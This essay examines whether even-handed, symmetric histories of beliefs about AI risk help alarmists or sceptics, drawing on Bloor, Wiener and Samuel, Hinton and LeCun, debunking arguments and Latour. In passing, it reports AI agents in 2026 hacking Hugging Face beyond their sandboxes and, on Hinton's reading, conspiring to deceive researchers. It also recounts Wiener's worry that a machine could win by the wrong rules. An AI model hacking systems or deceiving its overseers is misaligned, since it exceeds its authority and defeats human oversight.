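# Do even-handed histories of AI risk help those who dismiss it or those who sound the alarm?

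## What is a symmetric history of AI risk?

A symmetric history of AI risk is a history of people's beliefs about the dangers of artificial intelligence in which the author explains true and false beliefs by the same types of cause. The sociologist David Bloor set out this rule, the symmetry principle, in his 1976 book *Knowledge and Social Imagery*. It became a founding rule of science and technology studies (STS), the academic field that studies how people produce scientific knowledge and technology. An AI risk belief is any belief about how dangerous AI is, including the belief that it poses no danger.

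Scholars who write this way hear two opposite complaints. Some critics fear that tracing a warning to its social setting makes the warning easier to ignore. Others fear that far-fetched warnings look respectable when they are studied as patiently as sound ones. Defenders of the rule reply that they know of no other honest way to write history. The disagreement is sharper for AI because the argument over its risks is still unresolved, whereas readers of a book about Newton and Leibniz already know how the argument over gravity came out.

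### One checkers program, two conclusions

In May 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), published a warning in *Science* titled *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. His main example was a checkers program from IBM. A simple game program scores each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as pieces gained and mobility. A learning program also reviews past games and adjusts the weights to fit the ones that were won. Wiener (1960) reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play such a program could beat the person who had programmed it.

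He concluded from this that a machine may finish its task before any human has understood what it is doing, so that criticism comes too late to matter. He imagined a learning machine in charge of the button in a "push-button war". Its builders would have to train it on war games, because nobody could survive enough real wars to train it. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules at the cost of the country's survival.

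Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, rejected this. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote in *Science* that September, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that any intentions a machine seemed to have were the programmer's, or were derived from the programmer's by rules the programmer had specified. In his view, anyone who thought otherwise either believed in magic or thought human will was an illusion.

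Access to the evidence doesn't explain why Wiener feared the machine and Samuel scoffed, since both had the same kind of program in mind and Samuel knew it better than anyone. Each had a theory about people who disagreed with him. Wiener attributed the public's complacency to an "imperfect understanding" of modern machines, which is hard to apply to Samuel. Two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) attributed Wiener's fear to "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation".

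In the same draft, Samuel treated Wiener's earlier, calmer view differently. In 1952 Wiener thought computers were too simple, compared with the brain, to be dangerous in their own right. Samuel presented this as reasoning from a premise that later engineering overturned, but that Wiener could not have known was wrong. He thus explained Wiener's calm by his reasoning, but treated his later fear as a psychological problem. In another draft, Samuel guessed that recent advances in computing would have made the obsession worse, which comes close to conceding that the fear responded to evidence.

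Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun are having a similar quarrel today. They shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the neural network technology under today's AI. In July 2026 OpenAI's software agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked of them, and he blamed the leaky "sandboxes" that should have contained them. Hinton thinks the agents worked out how to collaborate and then conspired to deceive the researchers, according to Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. LeCun also says that many colleagues who worry have an agenda, and that the followers of effective altruism (a philosophical movement much concerned with AI risk) who work in the labs suffer from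 "paranoia", which is nearly the same word Samuel used.

### Bloor's four rules

Bloor wanted a sociology of knowledge that would explain both sides of a dispute in the same way, instead of citing reasons for one side's beliefs and diagnosing the causes of the other's. He called the project the strong programme and gave it four rules, which Shahryari (2021) restates in *A Tension in the Strong Program*.

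1. Causality: the scholar looks for the conditions that bring a belief about. Bloor expected "other types of causes apart from social ones" to play a part, in the wording that *The 'strong programme' and scientific anti-realism*, a set of university lecture slides, reproduces from his book.
2. Impartiality: true and false beliefs both need explaining, and so do rational and irrational ones, and successes and failures.
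3. Symmetry: "The same types of cause would explain, say, true and false beliefs."
4. Reflexivity: the rules apply to sociology too. A historian who traces Hinton's fear to his surroundings has to accept that someone else may do the same to her book.

A dispute about aircraft wings, which Bloor wrote a book about, shows the symmetry rule at work. Early in the twentieth century, researchers at Göttingen explained a wing's lift by a circulation of air around it. Mathematicians at Cambridge resisted the idea for more than a decade, but Göttingen turned out to be right. A symmetric history of the dispute explains both the mistake and the discovery by training and local habits of work, rather than saying that the Germans believed in circulation because wings really do work that way and the British were stubborn. The aviation magazine Flying provides the material for such a history. Cambridge mathematicians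 worked with an ideal fluid in which circulation could not arise, and nobody could solve the equations for a fluid with viscosity, like real air. Göttingen had a tradition of connecting ideal theory with practical engineering. Even so, the magazine describes the Cambridge side as "mathematical purism that paralyzed the British", which makes the Cambridge tradition sound like an affliction and the Göttingen one like plain good sense.

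The rule requires only that the types of cause be the same; the particular causes can differ. Bloor (2016) illustrates this with banks in *The Pendulum as a Social Institution*. The sociologist Robert Merton had explained some bank failures as self-fulfilling prophecies, in which depositors who think a bank is unsound withdraw their money and so make it unsound. Bloor objects that Merton applied this mechanism only to disasters, even though a sound bank also stays sound partly because its depositors trust it.

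According to Shahryari, Bloor objected that historians and philosophers credited true and rational beliefs to good reasons, and turned to economic pressure, politics or religious prejudice only when a scientist had gone wrong. A historian who does this first decides who was right, then looks for a different kind of cause depending on her verdict. She will find evidence on the winning side and bias on the losing side because she looked for nothing else on either side.

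AI research is an awkward case for historians who explain the winners and losers of a controversy in different ways. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, describes a controversy over neural networks that was settled against them in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s. A historian writing in 1975 who explained the critics by their evidence and the enthusiasts by their wishful thinking would have been tempted to swap the two explanations by 1990, although nothing about the 1960s had changed. Hinton and LeCun later won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks.

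Olazaran argues that the winning side's technical superiority is a result of the controversy's end and so cannot be its cause. The symmetry principle does not require a claim this strong. A symmetric history cannot treat the later verdict as a cause, but it can still treat the evidence people had at the time as one. In *Interview with David Bloor* (Briatte 2007), Bloor called it "completely indefensible" to interpret the strong programme to mean that evidence has no influence on scientists.

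Under this rule, a historian of 1960 would ask the same questions about both men, including what each had seen the program do and what each had at stake. Samuel had written the rules by which the program changed its weights, so its surprises may have looked to him like the results of his own work. Wiener had spent years on feedback and control, and a machine that outran its operator was the sort of fault he knew how to look for. Samuel's career was tied to computers, and Wiener had a book of 13-year-old predictions to defend. These are guesses, and evidence from the archives might overturn them.

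### Four things people call even-handed

"Even-handed" can mean that an author explains both beliefs by the same types of cause, doesn't say which is true, gives both equal space, or has equal confidence in both. Much of the quarrel over symmetry comes from confusing these meanings. The symmetry principle requires only the first.

A symmetric history can say who was right. Bloor told Briatte that the symmetry principle presupposes a division of beliefs into true and false, since otherwise there would be nothing to be symmetrical about. The historian of the wing dispute can say on her first page that Göttingen was right, as long as she doesn't use that fact to explain why people in Göttingen thought so. Many historians do keep quiet about who was right, and they may have good reasons, but the principle doesn't require it.

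A symmetric history need not give each side equal space. Someone writing the history of game-playing machines could spend 300 pages on Samuel and one on Wiener and still ask the same questions about both. Equal space also doesn't make an account symmetric. Within a week, *Fortune* published an article on Hinton's fears and one on LeCun, who doesn't share them, but this did not make LeCun's explanation of his opponents symmetric.

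The charge that annoys Bloor most is that the symmetry principle requires equal confidence in true and false beliefs. He calls this a "fantasy construction" of his critics. He says the principle asks for "equal curiosity" about true and false beliefs, and critics misread this as a claim that the beliefs are equally valid. A doctor can be equally curious about why one patient trusts a vaccine and why another refuses it, without doubting that the vaccine works.

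Nerlich (2021), in *Symmetry as false balance?*, asked whether the symmetry principle overlaps with false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. She also asked whether the principle might make harmful misinformation seem normal. A reader commented on the post that the truth of a claim is never enough to make people believe it. People have to learn how to read the evidence and whom to trust, so their trust needs explaining even when they are right. On this view, some readings of the evidence can still be better than others. Nerlich called the answer very persuasive, then asked why STS scholars were not doing more to help confused people decide whom to trust.

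The logic supports Bloor, but it settles less than he might like. A reader who sees two beliefs explained in the same way may wrongly conclude that the author rates them equally. To find out how often this happens, we would have to study readers, not just analyze the principle.

### True and warranted

A belief is warranted if the evidence available at the time supports it well, whether or not it later proves true. The history of AI includes correct beliefs held for bad reasons and well-supported beliefs that proved false.

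| | Warranted at the time | Unwarranted at the time |
|---|---|---|
| True | Wiener in 1960: a learning program can find strategies that its programmer did not foresee. | A member of the public in 1960: today's computers will not take control of us, because a machine can never do anything original. |
| False | Wiener in 1952, on Samuel's account: computers will stay severely limited beside the brain, so they pose no independent danger. | An invented alarmist of 1960: a computer that beats its programmer at checkers will be running the country within a year. |

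The entry for the public uses the reasoning behind the popular attitude that Wiener attacked. The conclusion was correct, since no computer of 1960 seized control, but the checkers program had already undercut the argument for it. Wiener's view of 1952 is the most debatable entry. Samuel says Wiener could not have foreseen how fast computers would improve, which makes the view reasonable for 1952. However, Samuel describes the view using the word "always", which the evidence of the day can hardly have supported. Later engineering overturned the premise about limits, but Hinton and LeCun still dispute whether computers pose an independent danger.

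Their beliefs about extinction cannot go into either row yet. A historian can still ask how well the evidence of 2026 supports each belief. The symmetry principle allows her to publish the answer, but it also requires her to explain why people hold these beliefs. Calling Wiener's 1960 belief warranted does not explain why he held it, because Samuel had the same evidence and did not draw that conclusion.

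The table also contains as much reassurance as danger, and the principle applies equally to both. A history that cites effective altruism to help explain why some people at AI labs are afraid should also consider how LeCun's circumstances bear on why he is not. Forlini mentions that he has a new company, AMI Labs, and that he considers talk of extinction bad for the AI industry. A historian who looked for interests and friendships only among the worried would be repeating the old habit, having picked a side in advance.

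### Three answers

One view is that symmetric histories undermine warranted warnings. Suppose a historian shows how a warning about AI spread through a particular movement, with its own donors and friendships. Even if she says she thinks the warning is sound, a reader who would rather not hear it can cite the donors and ignore the rest of her account. Bruno Latour, one of the best-known figures in science and technology studies (STS), came to worry that his field had given climate change deniers arguments in a similar way.

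Another criticism is that symmetric histories legitimise unwarranted warnings. On this view, a scholar who carefully reconstructs the reasons behind a weak scare makes it look more respectable than its evidence justifies, whatever she intended.

The remaining answer is that honest history requires symmetry. A historian writing in 2026 cannot explain Hinton's fear by its truth, because she does not know whether it is true. Even if she learned in 2040 that he had been right, she could not explain his fear that way, because it could only have come from things he could see or hear by 2026. This answer has opponents, including a philosopher who shares much of Bloor's relativism but argues that the symmetry rule makes it harder to explain why individuals believe what they do.

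These answers are compatible. Two of them predict how readers will respond to a symmetric history, so evidence about readers and partisans could support or refute them. The claim about honesty concerns what historians owe the people they write about, and it could be true even if symmetric histories do harm. Someone who held it would then have to decide how much harm to accept, or find a less harmful way to write. The usual complaints also overlook that both predictions have a counterpart for reassurance. An even-handed history could weaken a warranted belief that some AI system is safe, or help shield an unwarranted one from criticism.

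## Does explaining why people hold a belief give a reason to doubt it?

Sometimes it does, though less often than people assume. Readers who learn which donors and friendships a warning about AI spread through may find the warning less convincing, even though they have learned nothing new about AI. Philosophers disagree about when, if ever, that reaction is justified.

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with a belief whose cause is also a good reason for it. He believes that Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen, which is usually a boy's name. Similarly, a historian who explained Wiener's fear by what Wiener knew about the checkers program would be giving a cause that was also a reason. Adding the word "just" turns such an explanation into a criticism, because it implies that the cause fully explains the belief and gives no reason for it.

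### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of inferring that a belief is true or false merely from where it came from. *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (Srinivasan 2019) credits Ernest Nagel and Morris Cohen with coining the term in 1934. Its example is Xenophanes, an early Greek philosopher, who remarked that if horses and cattle could paint, they would paint gods that looked like horses and cattle. He was suggesting that the Greeks imagined their gods with human bodies only because they had human bodies themselves. Even if he was right about why the Greeks believed this, the gods might still have human bodies.

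In a 1938 book, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach separated the "context of discovery", meaning how someone arrived at a theory, from the "context of justification", meaning whether there is good reason to accept it. He seems to have wanted to answer the Nazis, who condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his own. He wrote the book in Istanbul, where he had fled after losing his post in Berlin.

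Still, a belief's origins can be relevant to whether we should hold it. Queloz (2018) argues in *How genealogies can affect the space of reasons* that the genetic fallacy is drawing conclusions from irrelevant facts about origins. Some facts about origins are relevant. Catholic clergy, for example, claim an authority passed down in an unbroken line from the Apostles, so evidence of a break in the line would count against the claim. Origins can also matter when we take an expert's word. Most of us cannot check whether Hinton is right that AI agents conspired to deceive researchers. If we rely on his judgment, then how he formed it is part of our evidence. It matters much less to a reader who can examine the agents' logs.

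### When a cause counts against a belief

A debunking explanation is an account of why people hold a belief that someone offers as a reason to doubt it. Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo, in *When and why people think beliefs are “debunked” by scientific explanations*, set out the usual form of the argument:

1. Some process explains our belief, and it would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true.
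2. If we learn this about a belief, we should give it up.

They imagine a virus that makes its hosts believe that sunlight is extremely dangerous. A host who learns that she has the virus no longer has a reason to believe this. But she has not learned that sunlight is safe. To find out whether it is, she would have to look at the evidence about sunlight.

Srinivasan calls the defect "alethic indifference", from the Greek word for truth. Eyesight mostly lacks this defect, but wishful thinking has it, because it produces pleasant beliefs whether or not they are true.

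This charge is harder to support when people have learned a belief from one another. Srinivasan (2015), in *The Archimedean Urge*, notes that she believes Paris is the capital of France partly because someone taught her that. This is no reason to doubt the belief, since her teachers would presumably have taught her something else if the capital had been Lyon. If a historian finds that an engineer at an AI lab picked up her fear of AI from friends in effective altruism, we need to know whether those friends would have been afraid whatever the evidence was. We can't learn that from a list of their donors, although it would help to know whether the donors had paid only for frightening conclusions.

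The argument needs adjusting for forecasts, because nobody's belief in 2026 can respond to events that have not happened yet. If Hinton is wrong and humanity is flourishing in 2100, he would very probably still be just as worried today. LeCun would probably be just as calm today if he were the one who was wrong. Taken literally, the first premise would debunk both men's beliefs, along with those of everyone else who makes predictions. It makes more sense to ask whether each man's belief responds to the evidence available now, for example whether Hinton would relax if the agents of 2026 had behaved better, and what they would have to do to worry LeCun.

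Historians can check whether people changed their minds when the evidence changed. Wiener was calm at first but became fearful as computers improved, which fits badly with Samuel's talk of an obsession.

### Why a general rule is hard to find

The virus is an easy case. Philosophers have had much more trouble finding a general rule that discredits beliefs like the virus victim's but not ordinary ones.

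One candidate rule is that you know something only if you would not have believed it had it been false. Srinivasan replies with an old sceptical puzzle. If you were a brain in a vat with no hands, receiving fake experiences, you would still believe that you weren't one, so by this rule you don't know that you aren't. If you also accept that people know whatever follows from what they know, you don't even know that you have hands. A rule that undermines even this knowledge gives no special reason to doubt what AI researchers believe.

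Another candidate rule is that a belief is unjustified if we can explain it without mentioning that it is true. This rule is a bad one, because leaving the truth out of an explanation doesn't show that it made no difference. As Srinivasan points out, a sceptic could explain her belief that there is a computer in front of her by the state of her brain and never mention the computer, although the computer may well have put her brain in that state. A historian can similarly explain the Göttingen researchers' belief by their training and never mention the air, which could still have affected what they observed. If the rule were right, every symmetric history would debunk every belief in it, including the ones everybody accepts, because the symmetry principle forbids the historian to explain a belief by its truth.

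Srinivasan thinks the debunker's most promising argument relies on a safety rule, which says that a belief isn't knowledge if the method behind it could easily have led to a false one. She imagines a critic who says that she is a feminist only because of left-wing indoctrination, and that a different education would have given her different views. She would answer that her method is to reflect on women's experiences, not to believe whatever her teachers believed. The critic would say that this answer assumes feminism is true. She thinks no neutral description of the method can settle the matter, because each side's description depends on what it already thinks of the belief.

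A historian of the AI lab would face the same problem. She could write that the engineer "adopted her friends' views" or that she "read the papers her friends recommended and found them convincing". Both might be accurate, but readers would find the first much more damaging.

The debunker's own beliefs are open to the same challenge. Srinivasan jokes that people are much more likely to accept the safety rule if they recently trained in philosophy at Oxford. If an accidental origin is enough to undermine a belief, it undermines belief in the rule too. She and White both doubt that any principle lets us infer a lack of knowledge from alethic indifference, though other philosophers have defended such principles. Their doubts seem well founded as an objection to a general rule, but they leave room for particular cases, like the virus, in which someone has shown that the cause would have produced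 the belief regardless of the evidence.

### Explanations that vindicate

An explanation of how a belief arose can also support it. Williams, in *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline*, calls an explanation of a change in outlook "vindicatory" if people on both sides have reason to see the change as an improvement. Srinivasan, in *Whistling a Thin Tune*, illustrates this with physics. Einstein's theory explains why Newton's gives nearly the right answers in familiar cases, so even a follower of Newton has reason to accept Einstein's theory.

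Williams thought the rise of liberalism was different from progress in science. Liberals defeated the defenders of the old aristocratic order without winning an argument, because the two sides had not agreed on what the argument was about. Srinivasan objects that Williams sets a harder test for ethics than for science. He compares Einstein's physics only with a closely related earlier theory, but expects liberals to satisfy rivals who share little with them. Many believers in the supernatural would have no reason of their own to welcome modern physics either.

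Wiener's change of mind between 1952 and 1960 passes at least the easier version of the test. If his earlier calm rested on the limits of computers, as Samuel says, then by his own standards he had reason to reconsider once those limits no longer held. This justifies his dropping the old reassurance, but not his further claim about learning machines and war, which Samuel never accepted.

Neither Hinton nor LeCun can yet explain how he came to his view in a way that the other would accept as justifying it. They disagree even about what the agents that hacked Hugging Face were doing. To change the other's mind, either would probably need evidence that both recognised as relevant.

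### Debunking one side, and debunking both

LeCun says that many of his worried colleagues have an agenda. If a reader believes him and discounts only their opinions, his view prevails just because she gave theirs less weight. But LeCun has interests too, so she has to apply the same discount to him. Similarly, histories that trace AI fears to ideology or religion raise the question of whether ideology or religion also explains why other people are not afraid.

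She need not discount both men's views equally. If she examined both and found that one had repeatedly changed his mind as the evidence changed while the other never had, it would be fair to trust the first more. Debunking only one side is unfair because she never makes that comparison.

If she instead ignores both men's opinions, she still has the arguments, and would have to find out what the agents did and whether a better sandbox would have stopped them. She should not conclude that there is no danger, or that the danger is 50%. The belief that AI is safe has causes too and needs its own evidence, though people who debunk warnings often treat safety as whatever is left once the warnings are gone.

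The historian's explanations are also open to doubt. In a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, Williams complained about critics who assume that the sociology of knowledge is better able to deliver truth about science than science is to deliver truth. A historian's theory of why Hinton is afraid could easily be less well supported than Hinton's theory of what the agents did.

Experiments suggest that people treat explanations of a belief as reasons to hold it more readily than as reasons to doubt it. Plunkett and colleagues asked 173 American adults about Michael, a fictional character who learns that a region of his brain is active when he considers one of his beliefs. Participants said how his confidence should change, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average answer was −0.40 when they read that the region usually goes with false beliefs, and 1.36 when they read that it usually goes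 with true ones. A third description, which the researchers had meant to be neutral, said only that the region is active for beliefs on that subject, but participants still thought Michael should become more confident, by 0.83 on average.

Later experiments suggested that this was because participants assumed a brain working normally was getting things right. Explanations that invoked a malfunction, such as "mini-seizures", removed this boost and sometimes reversed it. In a final experiment with 539 adults, atheists were more sceptical of a malfunction explanation than of a normal one for atheism, but less sceptical of it for belief in God. Theists showed no clear difference.

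LeCun says effective altruists in the labs suffer from "paranoia", which is a malfunction explanation. If these results carry over, people who already disagree with effective altruists will accept it most readily. The results also count against the idea that any causal account of a warning must weaken it, since people took a bland explanation as support. But brain scans are very different from history books, so this is only suggestive.

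### One history, two readers

Queloz argues in *Genealogy, Evaluation, and Engineering* that an account of what a genealogy does should include the person it is addressed to. A simple probability calculation shows why. All the numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose a historian writes a book about a warning that AI will cause a catastrophe. She describes who raised the alarm, who funded it and who listened, but never says whether the evidence supported the warning. Before opening the book, Reader A thinks there is a 20% chance that the warning is warranted, which is odds of 1 to 4. By Bayes' rule, Reader A should multiply these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding such a book if the warning is warranted, divided by the probability of finding it if it isn't.

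If the book would read the same either way, as a book about donors and friendships might, the ratio is 1 and she stays at 20%. A book that laid out the evidence in detail would read differently in the two cases, but then she could judge the evidence for herself.

Now suppose that Reader A takes the historian's silence as a hint. She thinks a historian who found a warning well supported would probably have mentioned it. She puts the probability of silence at 0.3 if the warning is warranted and 0.6 if it isn't. The ratio is 0.5, her odds fall to 1 to 8, and her new probability is:

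(0.20 × 0.3) / (0.20 × 0.3 + 0.80 × 0.6) = 0.06 / 0.54 ≈ 11%

Reader B had assumed that the warning was nonsense and gave it 2%. What strikes him is that a serious historian took such trouble over it. He thinks the probability of such serious treatment is 0.8 for a warranted warning and 0.2 for an unwarranted one. The ratio is 4, and his new probability is:

(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.2) = 0.016 / 0.212 ≈ 7.5%

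The same book has nearly halved Reader A's confidence and almost quadrupled Reader B's, moving one towards dismissal and the other towards alarm, though neither has learned anything about AI. The other combinations show that the readers' starting points don't determine which way they move.

| How the reader takes the book | Starting at 20% | Starting at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| It would read the same either way | 20% | 2% |
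| The silence is a hint against the warning | 11% | 1% |
| The serious treatment is a hint in its favour | 50% | 7.5% |

Both readers reason correctly, but they may be mistaken about how historians work. Many historians never say whether the beliefs they study are true, so their silence about a particular belief is not evidence for or against it.

She can say in her preface that she explains every belief in the book with the same care and never says whether any of them was warranted. If Reader A believes this, the probability of silence is 1 whether or not the warning is warranted, so the ratio is again 1 and Reader A stays at 20%. Reader B stays at 2% because he now expects serious treatment in either case. He might still wonder why she chose to write about this warning, so it would help if she explained that too.

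The statement works only as far as readers trust it. If Reader A thought there was a 50% chance that the historian followed her policy, Reader A would put the probability of silence at 0.65 if the warning is warranted and 0.8 if it isn't. She would then put the probability that the warning is warranted at about 17%.

Many readers never see such a statement. Historians who write for one another may leave it out because their colleagues already know the convention. When they do include it, they tend to put it in a preface or a chapter on method, but most people who hear of a scholarly book know it from a review or a quoted paragraph. Someone who quotes the paragraph about the donors to mock the warning has no reason to quote the preface. Experiments are needed to show how far readers take such hints, and the nearest evidence comes from studies of people reading balanced news articles.

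## What did Latour regret, and did constructivist critique help climate denial?

Latour regretted less than his reputation suggests, and nobody has produced good evidence that climate deniers took their arguments from his field. He was known for constructivism, the STS approach that studies how claims come to be accepted as facts through instruments, institutions and argument. In a lecture at Stanford in April 2003, he asked whether work like his had supplied arguments to the wrong people. Some colleagues have treated the printed version as a confession ever since.

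### From the Luntz memo to "matters of concern"

About three weeks before the lecture, a New York Times editorial quoted advice on global warming from Frank Luntz, a Republican strategist. Luntz seemed to accept that most scientists blamed pollution for the warming, writing that "the scientific debate is closing against us". But he advised his side to keep making "the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue", because people would change their views if they came to think the science was settled.

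Latour (2004), in *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?*, recognised the phrase, since he too had spent years trying to show the lack of certainty in how scientists construct facts. He wrote that he had not exactly meant to fool the public about a settled argument, but added "or did I?" He had wanted to free people from claims accepted as facts too early, and now feared that people were rejecting good evidence because they took it for ideology. Graduate students were still learning that facts are made up, while "dangerous extremists" used the same argument against findings that could save lives. He asked why it burned his tongue to say that global warming is a fact.

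Conspiracy theories also worried him. A bestselling book claimed that no plane had hit the Pentagon, and a neighbour in his French village thought him naive for believing that terrorists had attacked the United States. Conspiracy theorists disbelieve what everyone says, then explain events by powerful agents acting in secret. Latour thought that people who had read a sociologist like Pierre Bourdieu too quickly did much the same, with "society" or "capitalism" in place of the CIA. He called conspiracy theories an "absurd deformation" of his field's arguments, but he still recognised those arguments in them.

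Latour goes on to write that he is not trying to "reverse course" or to swear off constructivism, though the essay up to that point reads like a recantation. The sociologist Steve Fuller calls it the "white flag of surrender", according to Science Creative Quarterly's *Science Studies and its Mea Culpas*. Latour compares himself to an officer who checks whether the army's equipment suits a new enemy, which doesn't imply that it was wrong for the old one. He does admit that he was mistaken to believe that the only effective way to criticise a fact was to turn away from it and look at the conditions that made it possible. He now wanted to get closer to facts.

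Much of the essay attacks other critics. Latour says that when they dislike a belief, such as a religion, they claim the believers are projecting their wishes onto an object that does nothing. When they want to explain the believers, they appeal to facts from economics or genetics without asking how anyone established them. They don't criticize the things they love themselves, such as Shakespeare or bird-watching. He says they get away with this only because they never apply these different methods to the same thing. Bloor had made a similar complaint about historians.

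Latour wanted scholars to replace "matters of fact" with "matters of concern". A matter of fact is something that people present as settled and standing on its own. To treat it as a matter of concern is to describe it together with the people, instruments and institutions that hold it in place. His example is the space shuttle Columbia, which most people took for granted until it broke up in February 2003. Thousands of people then searched for debris in the mud, investigators collected it in a hall, and people could see how much it had taken to keep the shuttle flying. Latour hoped that readers who saw a fact in this way would conclude that it needed looking after.

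Latour admitted that readers usually concluded the opposite. Whenever he and his colleagues described the history of a fact, they seemed to weaken it, and he compared them to a clumsy waiter setting plates on a slanted table. He said he couldn't blame the readers. Reader A, who took a historian's silence as a hint against the warning she described, would be one of those readers.

In a 2015 book, Latour answered scientist friends who thought he had stopped being a relativist now that he believed in facts about the climate. "It is not I who have changed," he wrote, as translated in *The contradictions and dangers of Bruno Latour's conception of climate science* (Stamenkovic, 2019). Stamenkovic reads the 2004 essay as expressing no regret for Latour's earlier position. This is slightly overstated, since Latour did admit a mistake, but the mistake was about method and his remedy was a better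 kind of constructivism.

### Did climate deniers borrow from constructivists?

People who say that constructivism helped climate denial may mean that deniers borrowed its arguments, that the two groups' arguments merely look alike, or that constructivism left scholars unable to answer deniers. Borrowing is the most serious charge and the easiest to check, because it depends partly on dates.

Camargo (2026), in *Social Studies of Science and denialism*, dates the beginnings of STS to the mid-1970s, and Bloor published his four rules in 1976. The tobacco industry's campaign against research on smoking started well before that. The first articles with solid evidence that smoking damages health appeared in 1950, and the industry set about discrediting them almost immediately. In 1954 the heads of the biggest American tobacco companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with John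 W. Hill, who ran a powerful public relations firm. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that Hill had persuaded them it was better to support science than to shun it. By paying for research, they could amplify the scientists who doubted the link with disease and keep the question looking open. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway followed this strategy from tobacco smoke to global warming and found a small group of scientists at work in several of the campaigns.

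The tobacco industry later hired sociologists. According to Landman's *When "Social Values" Means Smoking*, the industry's Social Costs/Social Values Project paid respected academics in the late 1970s and early 1980s to develop arguments for smoking that did not mention health. One argument was that anti-tobacco campaigners acted out of self-interest. Peter Berger, who co-wrote *The Social Construction of Reality*, probably began consulting for the industry in 1979, according to SourceWatch's *Peter L. Berger*. A 1980 industry progress report listed his main task as showing that anti-smoking activists "have a special agenda which serves their own purposes".

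This is the closest anyone has found to a case of borrowing, so it deserves some weight. Berger, a famous sociologist of knowledge, gave the cigarette makers the debunking explanation they wanted. But his sociology was older than Bloor's, and the assignment broke the symmetry principle because it covered only one side's motives. The cigarette makers were very unlikely to pay for an even-handed study, which would also have examined their own agenda.

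The dates show that the tobacco strategy did not come from STS, but they don't rule out that somebody in the climate dispute picked up a constructivist argument decades later. Establishing that would require evidence such as a citation in a speech or a scholar on the payroll. Lynch (2017), in *STS, symmetry and post-truth*, asked whether any such causal chains exist, and called it "the height of hubris" for his field to take responsibility for manufactured controversies. The essayist in Science Creative Quarterly looked for direct evidence and found none compelling. The scholars who blame STS had offered only marginal cases, such as Berger's work for tobacco and Fuller's defence of creationists in the Dover court case over school biology lessons. As far as the essayist knew, research on the rise of the populist right never mentions STS.

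Demeritt's earlier study, *Science studies, climate change and the prospects for constructivist critique* (2006), likewise found "no substantive connections" between scholars of science and the climate sceptics close to the Bush administration. It describes how Senator James Inhofe, who believed that man-made global warming was the greatest hoax ever perpetrated on Americans, demanded "sound science" and wanted "credible, reproducible studies" as the gold standard. A think tank that challenged a government climate report argued that a hypothesis becomes a fact only after observed data have verified it. Constructivists had been attacking this picture of science for decades, and Inhofe's statements show no sign that he had learned from them.

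The claim that climate deniers borrowed from constructivists is a guess on present evidence, though Latour noticed that politicians can use incompatible arguments on different days.

### Do the arguments resemble each other?

They do up to a point, and the best example is the "hockey stick", a graph of average temperatures in the northern hemisphere that Michael Mann and his colleagues first published in 1998. Its later version goes back a thousand years. Thermometer records don't go back that far, so Mann's team estimated earlier temperatures from tree rings, ice cores, corals and lake sediment. Demeritt explains that scientists measure these materials, relate them statistically to known temperatures, and then combine many local records into one for the hemisphere. Each step involves judgement that someone could dispute, so the graph is a very good example for teaching students how scientists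 construct a fact.

The sceptics found it just as useful. In 2003 David Legates, a geographer, told a Senate committee that he disagreed with Mann's "construction" of the hemispheric average, and that scientists had to resolve the matter before the curve was "taken as fact". In 2005 Stephen McIntyre, a former mining engineer, and Ross McKitrick, an economist, charged that Mann's statistical method tended to produce hockey sticks even from random data. A committee convened by the National Academy of Sciences largely vindicated the graph in 2006.

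Despite the resemblance, the two sides draw different conclusions. A constructivist expects to find contestable judgements behind every measurement, even those everybody trusts, and so would not think Mann's graph wrong for relying on them. The sceptics treated those judgements as a defect. They wanted a standard of proof that hardly any reconstruction of the distant past could meet, and they ignored the other evidence for warming, such as the physics of greenhouse gases.

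In 2017, after the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election, the journal *Social Studies of Science* hosted a similar debate about "post-truth" politics, in which facts supposedly count for less than emotion and personal belief. In *Post-truth?*, the journal's editor, Sismondo (2017), denied that STS had led to such politics. He wrote that when scholars in the field say knowledge "could be otherwise", they very rarely mean that it "could easily be otherwise". They mean that producing different knowledge would have taken different institutions, ingenuity and ways of checking, which a Twitter account does not provide.

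Collins, Evans and Weinel (2017), in *STS as science or politics?*, replied that post-truth also takes hard work, citing the effort Joseph Goebbels put into "the big lie". They see a "clear resonance" between STS and post-truth politics, whether or not one caused the other. In their view, STS showed that making scientific facts takes political work, which encouraged people who wanted more democracy in science but also gave the radical right the same opportunity. They say the logic of symmetry "invites" the scepticism about experts that now dominates politics.

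Lynch thought they were using "symmetry" too loosely, since Bloor's rule doesn't call for distrusting experts or putting science to a vote. Lynch also had doubts about "post-truth", since many of the disputes people had in mind concerned ordinary lies, such as those about the size of the crowd at Trump's inauguration.

Fuller gladly accepts the charge. He describes post-truth as the symmetry principle applied to everything, and if right-wing politicians use the field's arguments, he takes that as independent confirmation that they are good arguments. Jasanoff and Simmet (2017), in *No funeral bells*, reject both the charge and the label. They argue that "post-truth" implies truth used to govern politics, but American companies were already accusing regulators of bad science in the 1970s, in disputes that were really about how far the state should control business. They also object that people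 who use the label treat truth as independent of society and use social causes to explain only the challenges to it, which is the habit Bloor wanted to break.

Lynch describes the rule correctly. But whether it "invites" scepticism depends on how people respond when they hear of it, and nobody in the exchange offered evidence about that. The shared premise, that experts make judgements and have interests, is also very ordinary. Any lawyer who has cross-examined an expert witness knows it, so Inhofe's allies probably didn't need to learn it from a sociologist.

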